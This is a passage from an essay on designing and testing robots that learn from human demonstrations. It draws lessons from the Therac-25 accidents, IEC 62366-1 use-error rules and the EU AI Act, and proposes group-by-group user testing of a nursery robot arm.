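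**Use error is a design matter.** IEC 62366-1 defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The definition applies whether or not the user was careless. It also includes being unable to complete a task, so it would cover someone who can't hold a cup upright with the joystick provided. All three documents set the same order of remedies. The designer should first remove the danger through the design, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training only for what is left. AECL's letter about the up-arrow key was closest to warnings and training, since it left clinics to work around a fault in the machine.

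Article 9 also requires providers to take account of the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, which would include the nursery in section 1 but not someone teaching a robot at home. The provision is less specific than the FDA's guidance, because a provider can consider a deployer's expected experience without testing anyone who has it.

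The AI Act requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. IEC 62366-1 instead excludes "abnormal use", a deliberate violation of normal use that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control through the interface. A designer can't put an action in this category just because the manual forbids it. For example, if a machine pauses harmlessly 40 times a day, its operators will predictably press the key to proceed without investigating each pause.

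Designers should keep protections that work whatever the operator does. The clearest example is the circuit that cut off the Therac-25's beam, which did not depend on how quickly the operator typed, whether she understood the error message or which part of the software had failed.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and a year later for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and it entered into force in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Many systems that learn from demonstrations may not count as high-risk, in which case Article 9 is useful to their designers only as a checklist.

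### How well the comparison fits a learner

The Tyler accidents support the argument that people who use a machine every day will do things its designers never tried. Practice had made the operator fast, but it also led her to type "x" by mistake, out of habit. The designer of a learner should expect the same from experienced users, even if laboratory tests with newcomers go well.

But she was doing her job efficiently, not trying to teach the machine as the users in Remark 3 would be. A learner that assumed expert demonstrations would have interpreted her quick work more easily than a beginner's. Her case therefore shows that experience produces unexpected behaviour, but not that it produces instructive demonstrations.

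The comparison is also weaker because a demonstrator supplies the goal. AECL could add a circuit that blocked a dose of 25,000 rads whatever the operator typed, because no patient should ever receive one. A robot that sees someone carry a cup at an angle has no similar standard for deciding that she is wrong. A designer who blocks every tilted cup will protect the joystick user from her lack of control, but will also overrule someone who likes to carry cups that way.

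Even on the Therac-25, the hardware could protect a patient only from doses that were never acceptable. If a doctor prescribed 180 rads and the operator typed 200, the circuit would not have stopped the treatment. Fixed limits have the same use for a robot that learns goals. A designer can cap the force of its grip or its speed near people without knowing what anyone prefers. Within those limits, the robot has to infer the goal, ask about it or hedge, as in section 8.

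This also affects what counts as a use error. When an operator mistypes a dose, the manufacturer can compare it with the prescription. The unintended result of a poor demonstration is a wrong inference about the person's goal, which nobody may notice until the robot acts on it. Instructive demonstrations are even harder to classify. If the instructions ask users to perform the task as well as they can, a detour made to teach the robot violates them. But such a detour is predictable and well meant, so a designer should plan for it instead of dismissing it as abnormal use.

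The other important difference is that a learner changes as people use it. The fault at Tyler was in the software from the beginning, and an edit for one patient did not alter the next patient's treatment. A bad demonstration, by contrast, can affect everything the robot does afterwards. If the designer pools demonstrations, a bad one can also affect people who have never met the demonstrator. A robot that is tested before sale may therefore behave differently a month later.

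The AI Act has provisions for this, though they leave much to the provider. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, the provider must design it to limit the risk that its own biased outputs will distort what it learns later. The provider can also specify certain changes during the original assessment so that they don't require a new one. For a robot that learns from demonstrations, the provider could specify how far retraining may change its behaviour, but would need some idea of what future users will demonstrate.

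### Testing a learner with each group of users

For the nursery's robot arm, the designer could start with the four kinds of people in section 1. Each group calls for attention to a different problem:

| Who demonstrates | What the test should look for |
|---|---|
| Skilled at the task, experienced at teaching | The learner mistakes a deliberate detour for a preference |
| Skilled at the task, new to teaching | The learner fails in parts of the tray that nobody demonstrated |
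| Experienced at teaching, unskilled at the task | The learner treats dropped plants as intended |
| New to both | The learner mistakes a limited reach for a choice of bin |

With the FDA's minimum of 15 people per group, this would take 60 participants. People who don't yet know what they want would need a separate test, because the designer can't score a learner against a preference that is still forming.

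The designer should first give each participant a goal, such as putting every plant in the far bin, without saying how to demonstrate it. Because she knows the goal, she can calculate the robot's regret when it acts on the goal it inferred. The test should include situations that the participant did not demonstrate. In a second round, participants would pursue their own goals and explain them separately. This round is less exact, but it can reveal goals that the designer left out of the learner's list.

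The instructions matter as much as the choice of people. The cooking pilot in section 3 told participants whether the robot would interpret their demonstrations as teaching, but this test should do so only if the manual will include that information. The designer should also keep the distractions of ordinary work in the test, such as a delay in the controls or a colleague waiting for the arm, since they may change how people demonstrate.

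A designer should set a limit on regret for every group before seeing the results, so that good results for skilled users can't hide bad ones for novices. She should also record how confident the learner was when it chose the wrong goal. An overconfident learner won't stop to ask, so a fixed limit on force or speed might be the only remaining protection.

Experienced users are the hardest group to recruit, because a new product doesn't have any. The designer could let a small group use the arm under supervision for several weeks before the final test. An afternoon of training would be a poor substitute, given how much the Maniformer team's operators improved over several weeks. A longer trial would also show what people do after they have seen the same harmless warning a hundred times.

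After each substantial round of learning, the designer should repeat the test and compare each group's regret with its earlier result. New demonstrations from skilled growers might make the arm faster but cause it to drop more plants when it works from a novice's instructions, and the average could still improve. If the designer has kept the previous version, she can restore it for the novices while she finds out why. Old recordings are useful for a quick check, but the test also needs new or returning participants in person, because people change their demonstrations in response to what the robot does.
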